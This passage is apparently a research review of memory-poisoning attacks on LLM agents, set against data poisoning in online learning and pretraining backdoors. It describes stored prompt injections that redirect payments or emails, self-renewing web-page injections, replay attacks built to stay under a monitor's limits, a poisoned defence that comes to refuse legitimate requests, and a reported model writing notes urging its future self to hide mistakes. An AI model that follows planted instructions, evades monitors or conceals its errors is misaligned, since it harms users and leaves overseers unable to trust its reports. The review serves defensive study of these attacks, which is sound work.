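Whether the attack works seems to depend a good deal on what the model wrote down. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored a plain forwarding instruction, and in none of the 23 where they had stored a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or nothing that named the address. This is only a correlation, since the models chose the wording themselves. Among the larger Anthropic models in the main test, Opus 4.5 saved nothing, and Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 kept the attacker's address only inside a security warning, if they kept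 it at all.

Ordinary tests of behaviour can therefore miss a dormant entry, just as they can miss a backdoor. The difference, on the stored-injection view, is that an operator can read the entry in memory before anything triggers it.

### Three familiar remedies

If memory poisoning is a stored injection, the established remedies for software should be enough, and operators would not need the theory of training. They would control who can write to memory and what can read from it, keep data separate from instructions, and delete bad entries.

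Some evidence supports access control. When Leong removed the tool that agents used to recall stored facts, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to zero for the seven open models whose results were reproducible. Some other models, unable to recall the rule, searched the document library and found the original memo. GPT-5.1 did this and emailed the attacker in 74 of 99 runs. When Leong blocked the search as well, neither of the two models tested sent anything to the attacker in 905 runs. These runs predate the bug fix, so the exact rates are uncertain. Access control can therefore work if it covers every route to the same text, but removing recall also prevents the agent from using its memory. Brodt and colleagues suggest milder measures, such as asking the user to confirm each write to long-term memory, though people make mistakes when they approve things.

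Separating data from instructions is harder. Web developers can stop a stored script by making the browser display it as ordinary text. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine cannot interpret the user's input as a command, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains. Language models have no such mechanism. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current defences try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". Its technical director for platforms research, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), names cross-site scripting (XSS) among the flaws where the distinction does exist. The XSS comparison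 therefore describes when the attack takes effect better than it describes how to fix it.

Leong's experiments show that the substitutes can be unreliable. Labelling recalled text as unvalidated made no difference to GPT-5.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, both of which emailed the attacker in all 50 runs. An explicit ban on acting on email rules from memory stopped GPT-5.1 every time but never stopped GPT-4.1-mini. In MemHarmBench, Wang and colleagues changed only the field stating which record a planted rule applied to, so that it no longer matched the current record. Claude Code then stored the rule 20 percentage points less often, but when it did store the rule, it still followed it more than 60% of the time.

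Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop false facts. A statement that Harbor Clearing receives the reimbursement is data, and a system that treated it strictly as data would still put the wrong name in the summary. This is a large gap, because planted facts were the most successful attacks in Xie's tests. Closing it requires using provenance to judge whether a source should be trusted on that point.

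The look-up argument relies most on deletion as a remedy, but deletion also needs testing because four of Leong's nine open models regularly saved the malicious content under more than one key.

A fourth possible remedy is to screen the text for attacks. Xie and colleagues tried four widely used open-source detectors, which caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks on arrival and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the stored text reappeared. They conclude that inspecting one interaction at a time cannot protect an agent with memory. The low rates may be partly due to the detectors' small size. In a separate test, Leong showed the compliance memo to three leading models from 2025 and 2026, and each flagged it in all 50 trials without flagging any of ten harmless documents. Because the trials repeated a single memo, they provide little evidence of how the models would do against an attacker who adapted.

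### When the agent rewrites what it stores

A database returns a malicious review exactly as the attacker typed it, but an agent that consolidates its memories may return text written entirely by the model. In one of Gadgil's trials, GPT-5.2 never ran the planted command to install the outdated package, but it reworded the instruction and moved it to a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The objection is that "stored injection" is the wrong name for an attack that can survive so much rewriting, because the agent stores a lesson.

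Xie and colleagues anticipated this. Their definition requires that influence derived from the attacker's content survive into a later session, and they state that the stored version "need not preserve the original injection verbatim". The agent may summarize, transform or index it. The comparison with taint is more useful here than the one with XSS, because a taint mark records where something came from, regardless of its wording. Under this definition, the instruction GPT-5.2 reworded still counts as the attacker's.

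The reply is sound, and it doesn't broaden the definition to include data poisoning, because the incorporation stage requires stored influence to re-enter the context, where the model reads it and a person could too. A poisoned training example affects the model without coming back as text.

Taint is harder to follow through a language model than through an ordinary program, though. Any part of the context may affect any part of the output, so a cautious tracker would have to mark everything the agent wrote after reading the note, including much that was harmless.

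The definition also requires some adversarial content to start from. MemForm's Path cases have none, because the false rule comes only from the order of true records. A tracker could correctly follow every record from source to summary and find nothing to mark.

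## Memory compared with models that update continuously

Like the MemForm agents that merged one record at a time, a model in online learning updates after every new example instead of training once on a finished dataset. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the online learner's rule as

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, zₜ),

where θₜ stands for the model's weights at step t and zₜ for the next example. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, describe an agent with persistent memory by a rule of the same form,

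Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ),

where Mⱼ is the memory at the start of session j and Cⱼ is what happened during it.

The shared form proves little by itself, since a bank balance also depends on the old balance and the latest payment. The comparison depends on how each rule combines the old state with the new input. Gradient descent, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇ℓ(θₜ, zₜ), adjusts existing parameters, so the effect of each example blends with the effects of earlier ones. Yang and colleagues describe two common memory designs that don't blend old and new content. A sliding window appends the latest session and cuts the oldest text once the memory exceeds a length limit. A retrieval store adds a new item and leaves the others unchanged.

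### How one poisoned update ages

Suppose a model keeps a running estimate θ of the usual size of an expense claim. After each claim z, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards z, using the rule θ ← θ + 0.1(z − θ). If the estimate is 100 and an attacker submits a false claim of 200, the estimate rises to 110. If every later claim is honest and equal to 100, each one removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the error after n honest claims is 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

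Now suppose the attacker instead gets the Harbor Clearing rule into an agent's memory, and only clean sessions follow.

| Clean updates since the poison | 0 | 5 | 10 | 22 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the running estimate | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Entry in a window that holds ten sessions | whole | whole | gone | gone | gone |
| Entry in a store with no size limit | whole | whole | whole | whole | whole |

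In a window of ten sessions, a poisoned entry keeps its full wording until the tenth clean session pushes it out, rather than weakening by a tenth with each session. In a store, the entry stays indefinitely but influences the agent only when it is retrieved. If the agent retrieves three entries per request and the user has since saved three that match the request better, the poisoned entry drops out of the context. A request with different wording can bring it back at full strength.

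An agent that merges its memories into a summary fits neither pattern. The model writing the summary may drop the rule at once or restate it as firmly as before, and no formula predicts which it will do.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Because the error in the running estimate fades, an attacker who wants to maintain it has to keep making false claims. A false claim of 200 at every tenth step would hold the estimate between about 106 and 115. An attacker who can vary the size and timing of each claim faces a control problem, in which the claims have to offset the fading of the error.

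Zhang and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form. At each step the attacker sees the learner's current weights and the next genuine example zₜ, and may replace it with an altered example aₜ. The step costs the attacker

gₜ = λ · d(θₜ, θ*) + c(zₜ, aₜ),

where the first term measures how far the model is from the attacker's target θ*, the second measures the size of the alteration, and λ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimize the sum of all these costs, with later ones counting slightly less. The attacker knows the update rule and all the data so far, but not the data to come. One solution is to plan many steps ahead, using past data as a stand-in for the future, then carry out only the first step and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

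In a small test, the learner tracked the centres of two clusters. Genuine data pulled the centres towards −1 and +1, while the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, an attacker who did nothing accumulated a penalty of 3,643. A greedy attacker, who minimized the penalty at each step separately, did little better at 3,372, because no single alteration to the data brought enough immediate benefit to outweigh its own penalty. An attacker who planned ahead reduced the total to 1,265, close to the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all the future data. The planner made large alterations early to move the model quickly to the target, then needed only small ones to hold it there. The same pattern appeared on real data.

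This attacker is unusually powerful: it sees the weights at every step and can alter every example. The learners were also very simple. Still, the result shows why spreading poison evenly can be a poor strategy against a model that keeps updating.

The best timing also depends on when the attacker needs the model to be wrong. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes a semi-online setting, where only the final model matters, from a fully online setting, where the model is in use as it learns and the attacker wants errors throughout the data stream. The semi-online setting roughly fits an attacker who wants an expense assistant to misdirect one large payment, and the fully online setting fits one who wants it to be unreliable every day.

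Wang and Chaudhuri let an attacker who knew the whole stream change a limited number of its 400 examples. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, where few clean examples remained to undo the damage. Fully online attacks made their changes nearer the beginning, and on some datasets spread them out. The most effective fully online method was generally "teach-and-reinforce", which can make some of its changes at the start and the rest at regular intervals. When the learning rate fell quickly, attacks in both settings concentrated on the beginning, because the early examples had the most effect on the model. Attacks designed for a fixed dataset, which ignored the order of the stream, did worse than the best online attack.

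### When clean data can keep up

If clean examples undo poison, a defender mainly needs to slow the poison down. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies filters that reject examples with suspicious values, the simplest of which rejects any example whose numbers are too large. Suppose an attacker facing this filter can add poison anywhere and cares only about the final model. The number of examples the attacker needs to bring the model within a distance ε of the target grows with log(1/ε), so getting ten times closer takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

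The fully online setting is more realistic than the 2018 one. The attacker knows only the data that has arrived so far, can add poison only at positions fixed in advance, and wants the model to make errors throughout the stream. The outcome depends on the task. Two constructed cases show why. Both use the same simple filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

In the first task, every input is either +1 or −1 and the label is its sign. One clean example is enough to learn the task, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second task, inputs have 10,000 dimensions and each clean example is non-zero in only one of them, so it corrects only one of the 10,000 weights, while a poisoned example can shift many. With probability above 99%, the attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

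Real data followed the same trend when poison made up a tenth of the stream. Error rates were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features per case and highest on film reviews with 100 features each, where an attack on a weakly defended model could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Two image datasets fell in between, although their images had 784 features each, because the images were similar in layout. Of the filters tested, the Slab defence worked best on every dataset. It measures how far an example lies from the average of its class along the line joining the two class averages. A strict filter can backfire because it also rejects clean examples, which slows the learning that would have repaired the damage.

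An agent's memory is probably more like the second task. It may cover hundreds of subjects, while an ordinary session deals with one or two. Forty sessions about meeting rooms won't correct a false rule about payees. Even a session about expenses may not help, because a correct record of one payment can be stored alongside the false rule without contradicting it.

### Attacks on what a model rehearses

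Models trained on a series of tasks tend to get worse at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to store some old examples in a replay buffer and mix a few into each new round of training. Replay can also prolong the effect of poisoned data. If the false claim of 200 enters the buffer and the model trains on it again at every tenth step, the estimate stays between 106 and 115 without further effort from the attacker.

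An attacker can also do harm without adding anything to the buffer. Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, consider an insider who controls only which stored examples the model replays. The insider cannot change the examples, their labels or the model. A monitor checks that the amount of replay stays constant and that each class gets roughly its usual share.

Let p₀ be the usual shares and uᶜ the model's recent average error on class c. The attacker chooses new shares p to make

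Σ uᶜpᶜ as large as possible, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ,

where D measures the difference between the two sets of shares and δ is the most that the monitor allows. Giving more practice to the classes that the model finds hardest may sound helpful, and legitimate systems sometimes do it. But the total amount of replay is fixed, so other classes get less practice and the model forgets them.

Sharshar and colleagues solved the problem for two measures of difference. For Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the best attack multiplies each class's usual share by exp(αuᶜ) and rescales the results to sum to one, with α as large as the limit allows. For total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, the best attack moves rehearsal from the classes with the lowest error to those with the highest. With ten equally common classes and δ = 0.1, the attacker could stop rehearsal of one class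 and double that of another.

The tests covered four image collections and four replay methods. On CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, a model with basic replay ended with 50.4% accuracy. The KL attack reduced this to 29.3% and the total-variation attack to 25.1%. Across all 16 combinations of dataset and method, the KL attack lowered accuracy by between 36% and 53% of its original value. The total-variation attack often did somewhat more damage but was easier to detect.

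These losses are surprisingly large for such small changes in the class shares. In 12 of the 16 KL cases, 95% of the training batches used about 5% or less of the permitted difference. The attack also favours the examples with the highest error within each class, which a check on class shares cannot detect. Selecting those examples may account for much of the damage.

### What carries over to agents

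Replay has the most direct parallel in agent memory, because an agent that retrieves an entry for every matching request is rehearsing it. Sharshar and colleagues suggest that systems that select memories for a language model may have a similar weakness, though they didn't test any. MemForm's Selection cases, where the attacker decided which true records the agent kept, support the suggestion. Repair differs, because a model deprived of practice has lost something from its weights and needs more training to recover it, even after the sampler is corrected. If an agent's search fails to retrieve a good record, the record is still in the store.

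The order in which data arrives affects poisoning in models that update continuously, but among agents it matters only for those that merge their records. For these agents, the recency effect in MemForm matches Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that placing poisoned data late worked in the semi-online setting.

An attacker can also adapt the timing of an attack on an agent's memory, but with less information. In the control problem, the attacker reads the learner's weights at every step. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the agent's memory, weights or history, and who therefore has to guess whether the poison is still there unless the agent's behaviour reveals it.

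The gradual fading does not apply to memory, and neither do the results that depend on it. The formulas for how fast an attacker can move a model, and how fast clean data can move it back, describe small numerical steps. The filters also need numerical inputs. A memory store may index its entries by vectors, but the vectors for a sentence naming Harbor Clearing and one naming Northstar Travel could be very close together, so distance from the average would be a poor sign of which sentence is false.

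### Agents that renew their own poison

In the online-learning studies, the attacker has to maintain the poisoning. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that makes the agent maintain it instead. The agent saves instructions hidden in a web page, including one to return to the page before it acts. Each visit puts the attacker's text back among the most recent items in memory, so a sliding window never drops it.

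The team tested this with Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents with a sliding window did three tasks that led them to the page, then 20 unrelated ones. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window had filled, but the self-renewing text was still present at every step. The attacker only had to leave the page online. Editing the page would also change the agent's instructions, as in the ChatGPT demonstration that used GitHub, which would give the attacker some control even without access to the memory.

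Attackers face a different problem with retrieval stores, because an entry saved during a shopping task may not match a later request about flights. Yang and colleagues therefore surrounded the malicious instructions with varied sentences on common subjects. After 300 tasks that exposed the agent to the page, its store of 3,000 entries contained about 240 copies of the instructions, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious.

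Torres, Shrestha and Misra (*When Agents Remember Too Much*, 2026) object that the attack needs an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. The objection is fair for the retrieval test. An exact-match check might miss copies with different wrapping, but a check that compared meanings would probably catch many of them. The objection doesn't apply to the sliding-window test, which used three exposures and depended on renewing the text instead of accumulating copies.

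Yang's own results show a stronger limit on the attack. It succeeded about 77% of the time when agents stored their raw history, about 12% when they stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when they stored refined experiences. Rewriting apparently removed much of the long block of instructions as noise. In the OEP attack, however, reflection produced the harmful rule, possibly because OEP's poison looked like a lesson, while Yang's was a command, which an agent has little reason to keep when summarizing lessons.

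The attack in *SkillJack* (2026) likewise relies on the agent to turn poisoned experiences into lasting skills. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) reports a related weakness in Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system that watches an agent, judges whether it has done something harmful, and writes a security rule to prevent a repetition. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the action harmful. But the rule it wrote was often too broad, treating membership changes as dangerous even when an authorized user had asked for them.

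Over ten runs with the model Nemotron, agents using a clean version of SED completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After a single poisoned episode, they completed 18 (36%), because the defence refused legitimate requests. Their work on unrelated tasks did not suffer, and the original injection, which the defence had learned from, failed in all 60 later attempts. Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. A second batch of ten runs gave a milder result, with 52% completed.

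The poison's effect partly faded as harmless sessions accumulated. The completion rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but requests to add several people at once remained affected, and Noor and Jiang never saw SED delete the rule. Another of their experiments suggests why a stored rule can persist through many harmless sessions. They tried to bury a useful security rule under many additional memories, but it kept its high rank because SED retrieves rules by relevance. A harmful rule on the right subject should stay highly ranked for the same reason.

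The attack works only if the agent first follows the injection. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not do so in these tests, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. For susceptible agents, Noor and Jiang tried two remedies. The first showed SED a similar but legitimate request when it wrote the rule, and the second tested each new rule on generated legitimate requests before saving it. In the second Nemotron batch, the first remedy raised completion from 52% to 82%, and the second raised it to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b, the first raised completion from 44% to 72%, and the second raised it to 60%.

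SED could also poison itself without an attacker. Its judge sometimes marked a legitimate action, such as adding a colleague from the same company, as harmful, and SED then wrote a restrictive rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

*OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes another case without an attacker, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During training, an unreleased model put jailbreak-like instructions into 27 of the summaries that carry a long task into a fresh context, and at least one of these changed what the model did next. In separate training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI flagged 2.15% of such summaries for encouraging the model to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour, and the model often complied in the next context.

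## How many poisoned items an attack needs

Yang's self-renewing attack left about 240 copies of its instructions in a store of 3,000 entries, or 8% of the total. Most attackers could not count on planting that many. How many they need depends on whether the share of poisoned items or their number determines success. If the share matters, adding clean data protects a model or an agent, because the attacker has to add poison in proportion. If the number matters, the same few items can corrupt a huge collection as easily as a small one.

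### A fixed number of training documents

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of that text, such as 0.1%, which is impractical to plant for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset.

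Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked just as well when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

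Souly and colleagues then tried two other backdoors. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The other backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reviews earlier fine-tuning attacks and likewise reports that they need tens of poisoned examples.

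When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour, and that a dense batch uses up many examples in one update. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and at uneven rates.

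The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests something closer to a useful attack, in which a trigger makes the model emit a malicious payload when it writes shell commands. With one of two poison designs, the success rate after the first round of fine-tuning was 2.0% for a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 8.7% at 1.7 billion and 16.2% at 4 billion (interval 3.9% to 26.0%). The larger models were no safer, but these rates are well below that of the gibberish backdoor, which worked reliably. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives a scaling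 law for the damage, but its exact results hold for a stylized model, and how they relate to real language models is still an open question.

### How much poison the best learner could survive

An older theoretical idea seems to imply the opposite, that the number of poisoned examples a learner can tolerate grows with the dataset. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a particular question correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. (The paper writes the limit as Θ(N/n), which leaves out a constant factor.) If a question takes 50 clean examples and the dataset holds 10,000, the limit is roughly 200.

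If 200 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, or one in 50, a random sample of 50 will contain one poisoned example on average. Intuitively, this is why the learner can no longer rely on getting the clean sample it needs.

A more careful version of the argument compares two possible worlds, U and V, in which the question has different right answers. The largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event is δ. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove that a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart. They also prove that an attacker who changes δN of a dataset's N examples on average can make a dataset from U look exactly like one from V. If about 1/δ examples are also enough for the learner, then n, the number it needs, is about 1/δ, and the attacker can succeed by changing about N/n examples. This condition has to be proved separately for each kind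 of problem, so the general statement remains a conjecture.

They did show it for several simple problems. The one most like an agent's memory has m possible inputs with unrelated answers, so the learner can only memorize. The learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen the input in question. The attacker needs about N/m poisoned examples, which is also the number of times that input appears in the data. The attacker therefore has to match the number of honest examples *of that input*, and examples of other inputs don't matter.

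This partly reconciles the conjecture with the constant count. If N doubles because the data now covers twice as many subjects, m doubles too, and N/m stays the same. A backdoor trigger is the extreme case, since clean text contains almost no examples of the trigger, and adding more clean text contradicts nothing the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution, and both explanations could be true.

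In any case, the two results don't conflict formally. The conjecture sets a ceiling on what the best defence could achieve against an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. It promises nothing for ordinary training with no defence. (It does imply that one known defence, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, is close to the best possible.)

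### Competition for places in the context

An agent that retrieves k entries shows the model those k and none of the others. Write s(q, e) for the similarity between a request q and an entry e. A poisoned entry p then reaches the model if

the number of entries e with s(q, e) > s(q, p) is less than k.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the store. A large store protects the agent only if it contains more entries that match the request better than the poison does.

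Suppose the expense assistant retrieves five entries, and three of its stored notes match a request better than the Harbor Clearing rule. The rule ranks fourth, so the assistant retrieves it. It would still rank fourth if the user saved 100,000 notes about meeting rooms, but two more good notes about payees would push it down to sixth, and the assistant would no longer retrieve it.

*AgentPoison* (Chen et al., 2024) describes the earliest of the attacks on agent memory discussed here. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that moves the vector of any request containing it into a small, separate region, then places the poisoned entries in that region, where few clean entries compete with them to be retrieved. The attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, with poison making up less than 0.1% of the store. Even a single poisoned entry with a one-token trigger succeeded at least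 60% of the time. But the attacker wrote to the store directly, which an outsider usually can't do.

MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to record false reasoning, then shortens the queries step by step until the stored record looks like an answer to a normal request. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original tests, which began with little in memory, over 95% of injections were stored and over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

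An attack needs neither a trigger nor a special query if the poison resembles ordinary work. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data-analysis agent 100 harmless records of past tasks and 10 poisoned ones that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (48%) were poisoned, although poisoned records made up only 9% of the store. The agent combined a keyword search with a similarity search, so a record had to do well in only one of them. However, Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the requests, and they did not measure what the agent did after retrieving the records.

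Many newer memory systems filter and rewrite what they store, which made the older attacks much less effective. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested those attacks on three such systems, each holding 2,000 clean records and one poisoned one. AgentPoison succeeded at most 31% of the time and MINJA at most 26%, because the rewriting dropped the trigger, reworded it, or stored it separately from the malicious content. The team's own attack, also called MemPoison, uses a trigger that resembles a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they summarize. It places the trigger in a sentence that makes no sense without the malicious content. This attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of tests. When the number of clean records rose from 1,000 to 7,000, the single poisoned record still came first in over 95% of searches that contained the trigger. Among 8,000 clean records, adding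 a second poisoned record raised this to 100%, where it stayed with a third and fourth.

PipePoison, the attack in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), works through content that the agent finds for itself, such as a web page. The attacker refines the text on private copies of similar agents and never interacts with the victim. The agents' memory stores also contained the right answers to the test questions, which competed with the poison. Even with 3,000 clean entries, the agents followed the poison in 59% to 69% of tests. In the worst of four settings for the attacker, the rate at which the agent retrieved the poison fell from 99% to 77% as the store grew from 100 entries to 3,000.

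The test with the widest range of collection sizes was on document search, not agent memory. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, wrote one poisoned passage for each of 3,452 questions and added them to collections of 100,000 to 21 million passages. The poisoned passage reached the top ten results for 86.4% of questions in the smallest collection and 74.2% in the largest, a drop of 12 percentage points for a collection 210 times as large. The attacker could see inside the search model, and the figures for the largest collections come from a sample of 1,500 questions. Against five other search models, the same passages reached the top ten 64.7% of the time on average.

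| Attack | Source | Poisoned and clean items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Chen and colleagues | Poison under 0.1% of the store | Attack succeeds at least 80% of the time on average |
| MINJA | Sunil and colleagues, on the original tests | Records stored through ordinary queries, with little earlier memory | Attack succeeds over 70% of the time on most datasets |
| MemoryGraft | Srivastava and He | 10 poisoned, 100 clean | 47.9% of retrieved records are poisoned |
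| MemPoison | Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 poisoned, 1,000 to 7,000 clean | Poison ranks first in over 95% of searches with the trigger |
| PipePoison | Zang and colleagues | Poison from one outside source, 3,000 clean | Agent follows the poison in 59–69% of tests |
| SilentRetrieval | Qian | 1 poisoned passage per question, among 100,000 or 21 million | Poison reaches the top ten for 86.4% or 74.2% of questions |

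The strongest of these results depend on text that the attacker has tuned to rank high in searches. Untuned poison does much worse. In a store that held 2,000 clean records and kept every record word for word, MINJA's single poisoned record came first in only 6% to 45% of searches.

Poison that reaches the context still competes with whatever else the agent retrieved, because the model reads it all together. Raising k can therefore help an attack by letting in more poison, or weaken it by letting in more clean records. When Zang and colleagues used a k of one, the agents followed the poison in 34% to 39% of tests. At a k of five, they followed it in 67% to 73%, because more of the poison got in. Raising k further changed little. In a test with five poisoned records, Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the weaker attacks worked best when k was also about five, and worked less well above that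 because every additional place went to a clean record. Qian's results also fit this pattern. As the collection grew, the rate at which the system endorsed the false answer fell by 18 points (from 59.8% to 41.5%), while retrieval of the poison fell by 12 points. Endorsement probably fell further because the passages around the poison were better.

An attacker may also need several attempts to plant one record. On Hermes, an open-source agent whose model decides what to save, Claude Opus 4.6 stored MemPoison's record in 20% of trials. If attempts are independent, planting one record would take about five on average. When other software did the storing, however, Opus followed the poison 88% of the time. Zang and colleagues found that competition from other items also makes storage less likely. Agents stored the poisoned item in 75% to 83% of tests when it was the only result a tool returned,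 and in 52% to 61% when it was one of ten.

### When a few correct entries protect the agent

Sunil and colleagues give the best evidence that correct records in an agent's memory can defeat an attack. Their agent answers questions about hospital records, and the attacker wants a question about one patient to return another patient's data. The first tests began with an empty memory, as does the formal set-up of *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark. After two poisoned queries, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B, both models from 2024. The team then started the agent with six correct records, two about the patient under attack and four general medical queries. The success rate fell to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. Using four poisoned queries instead of two made no significant difference.

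Six correct records weakened the attack, which thousands had failed to do in the other studies, mostly because of how this agent searches. It retrieves the three records with the smallest edit distance from the question, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The question names one patient and the poisoned records name two, so the correct records were closer. When the agent retrieved ten records, enough to include all six correct ones and all four poisoned ones, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% and 27%. These rates were still below the original ones, so the correct records apparently also helped once the model was reading them. This seems to have been the main protection for Llama, which accepted nearly all of the poison even with the six correct records in place, but imitated the correct examples.

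Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. They may be right for this search method, since the same question about another patient can differ by only a few digits and would easily rank above the poisoned items. But they tested one question about one pair of patients, and their attacker did not try to match the question's wording. When an attacker does, as Qian's does, the attack's success falls far less as the collection grows.

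Zang and colleagues separated the effect of how much honest memory an agent has from the effect of what that memory is about. They used a system that favours recent memories and ran 100 more sessions after the poisoning. Agents still followed the poison in 57% to 66% of tests when the new memories were unrelated to the attack, and in 49% to 59% when they were on the same subject. Related memories protect better, as the condition for reaching the top k would suggest, but they protect only modestly against a tuned attack.

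Tests of a safety guard called Membrane suggest that even heavy poisoning may do little harm. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the guard, which screens requests before they reach a model. Each entry in its memory describes a way of attacking the model, the conditions for blocking a request, and the similar but innocent requests to let through. The researchers poisoned the memory at rates of up to 20% to try to make the guard let harmful requests through. It let through at most 2.5% of them, compared with 2.1% when the memory was clean, even when the attacker could write entries directly into the memory.

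Choi and colleagues explain this by noting that the guard treats the entries as advice, not as verdicts. That is plausible, but little of the poison reached the guard in the first place. Poisoned entries turned up in fewer than 10% of retrievals, and a second check removed between a third and 44% of the ones that did. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed. Together with MemoryGraft, though, it shows that the share of poison in a store is a poor guide to how often the poison is retrieved. In MemoryGraft, poison was 9% of the store but nearly half of what was retrieved, while here it was 20% of the store and was rarely retrieved.

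The poison did do damage when the attacker aimed to make the guard refuse innocent requests. False refusals rose from 10.8% to 32.1% when the attacker could write to the store, and to 15.4% when the attacker could only influence the guard's feedback. Noor and Jiang's attack on another self-updating defence did the same kind of damage with a single episode. Poisoned memory can evidently make a guard too cautious even if the guard treats memory as advice. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the search kept the poison out completely and returned false refusals to 10.8%. Choi and colleagues did not test attackers who know the guard's own instructions, and a guard makes a simpler decision than an agent that carries out tasks, so the result may not extend to the expense assistant.

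### Why the two results look alike

As in the constant-count result for training, clean data on other subjects gives almost no protection to agents that look up separate records. But poisoning a memory store can take only one record, whereas poisoning training took hundreds of documents.

A training attack needs many poisoned documents because each one moves the model's weights only slightly. The backdoor appears once enough of these changes have added up, which took somewhere between 100 and 250 documents in Souly's case. In a memory store, a single entry can be enough, because the model reads its whole text if the agent retrieves it. Further copies help the attacker by taking up more of the retrieved results or by matching more kinds of request, but they don't make the first copy any stronger.

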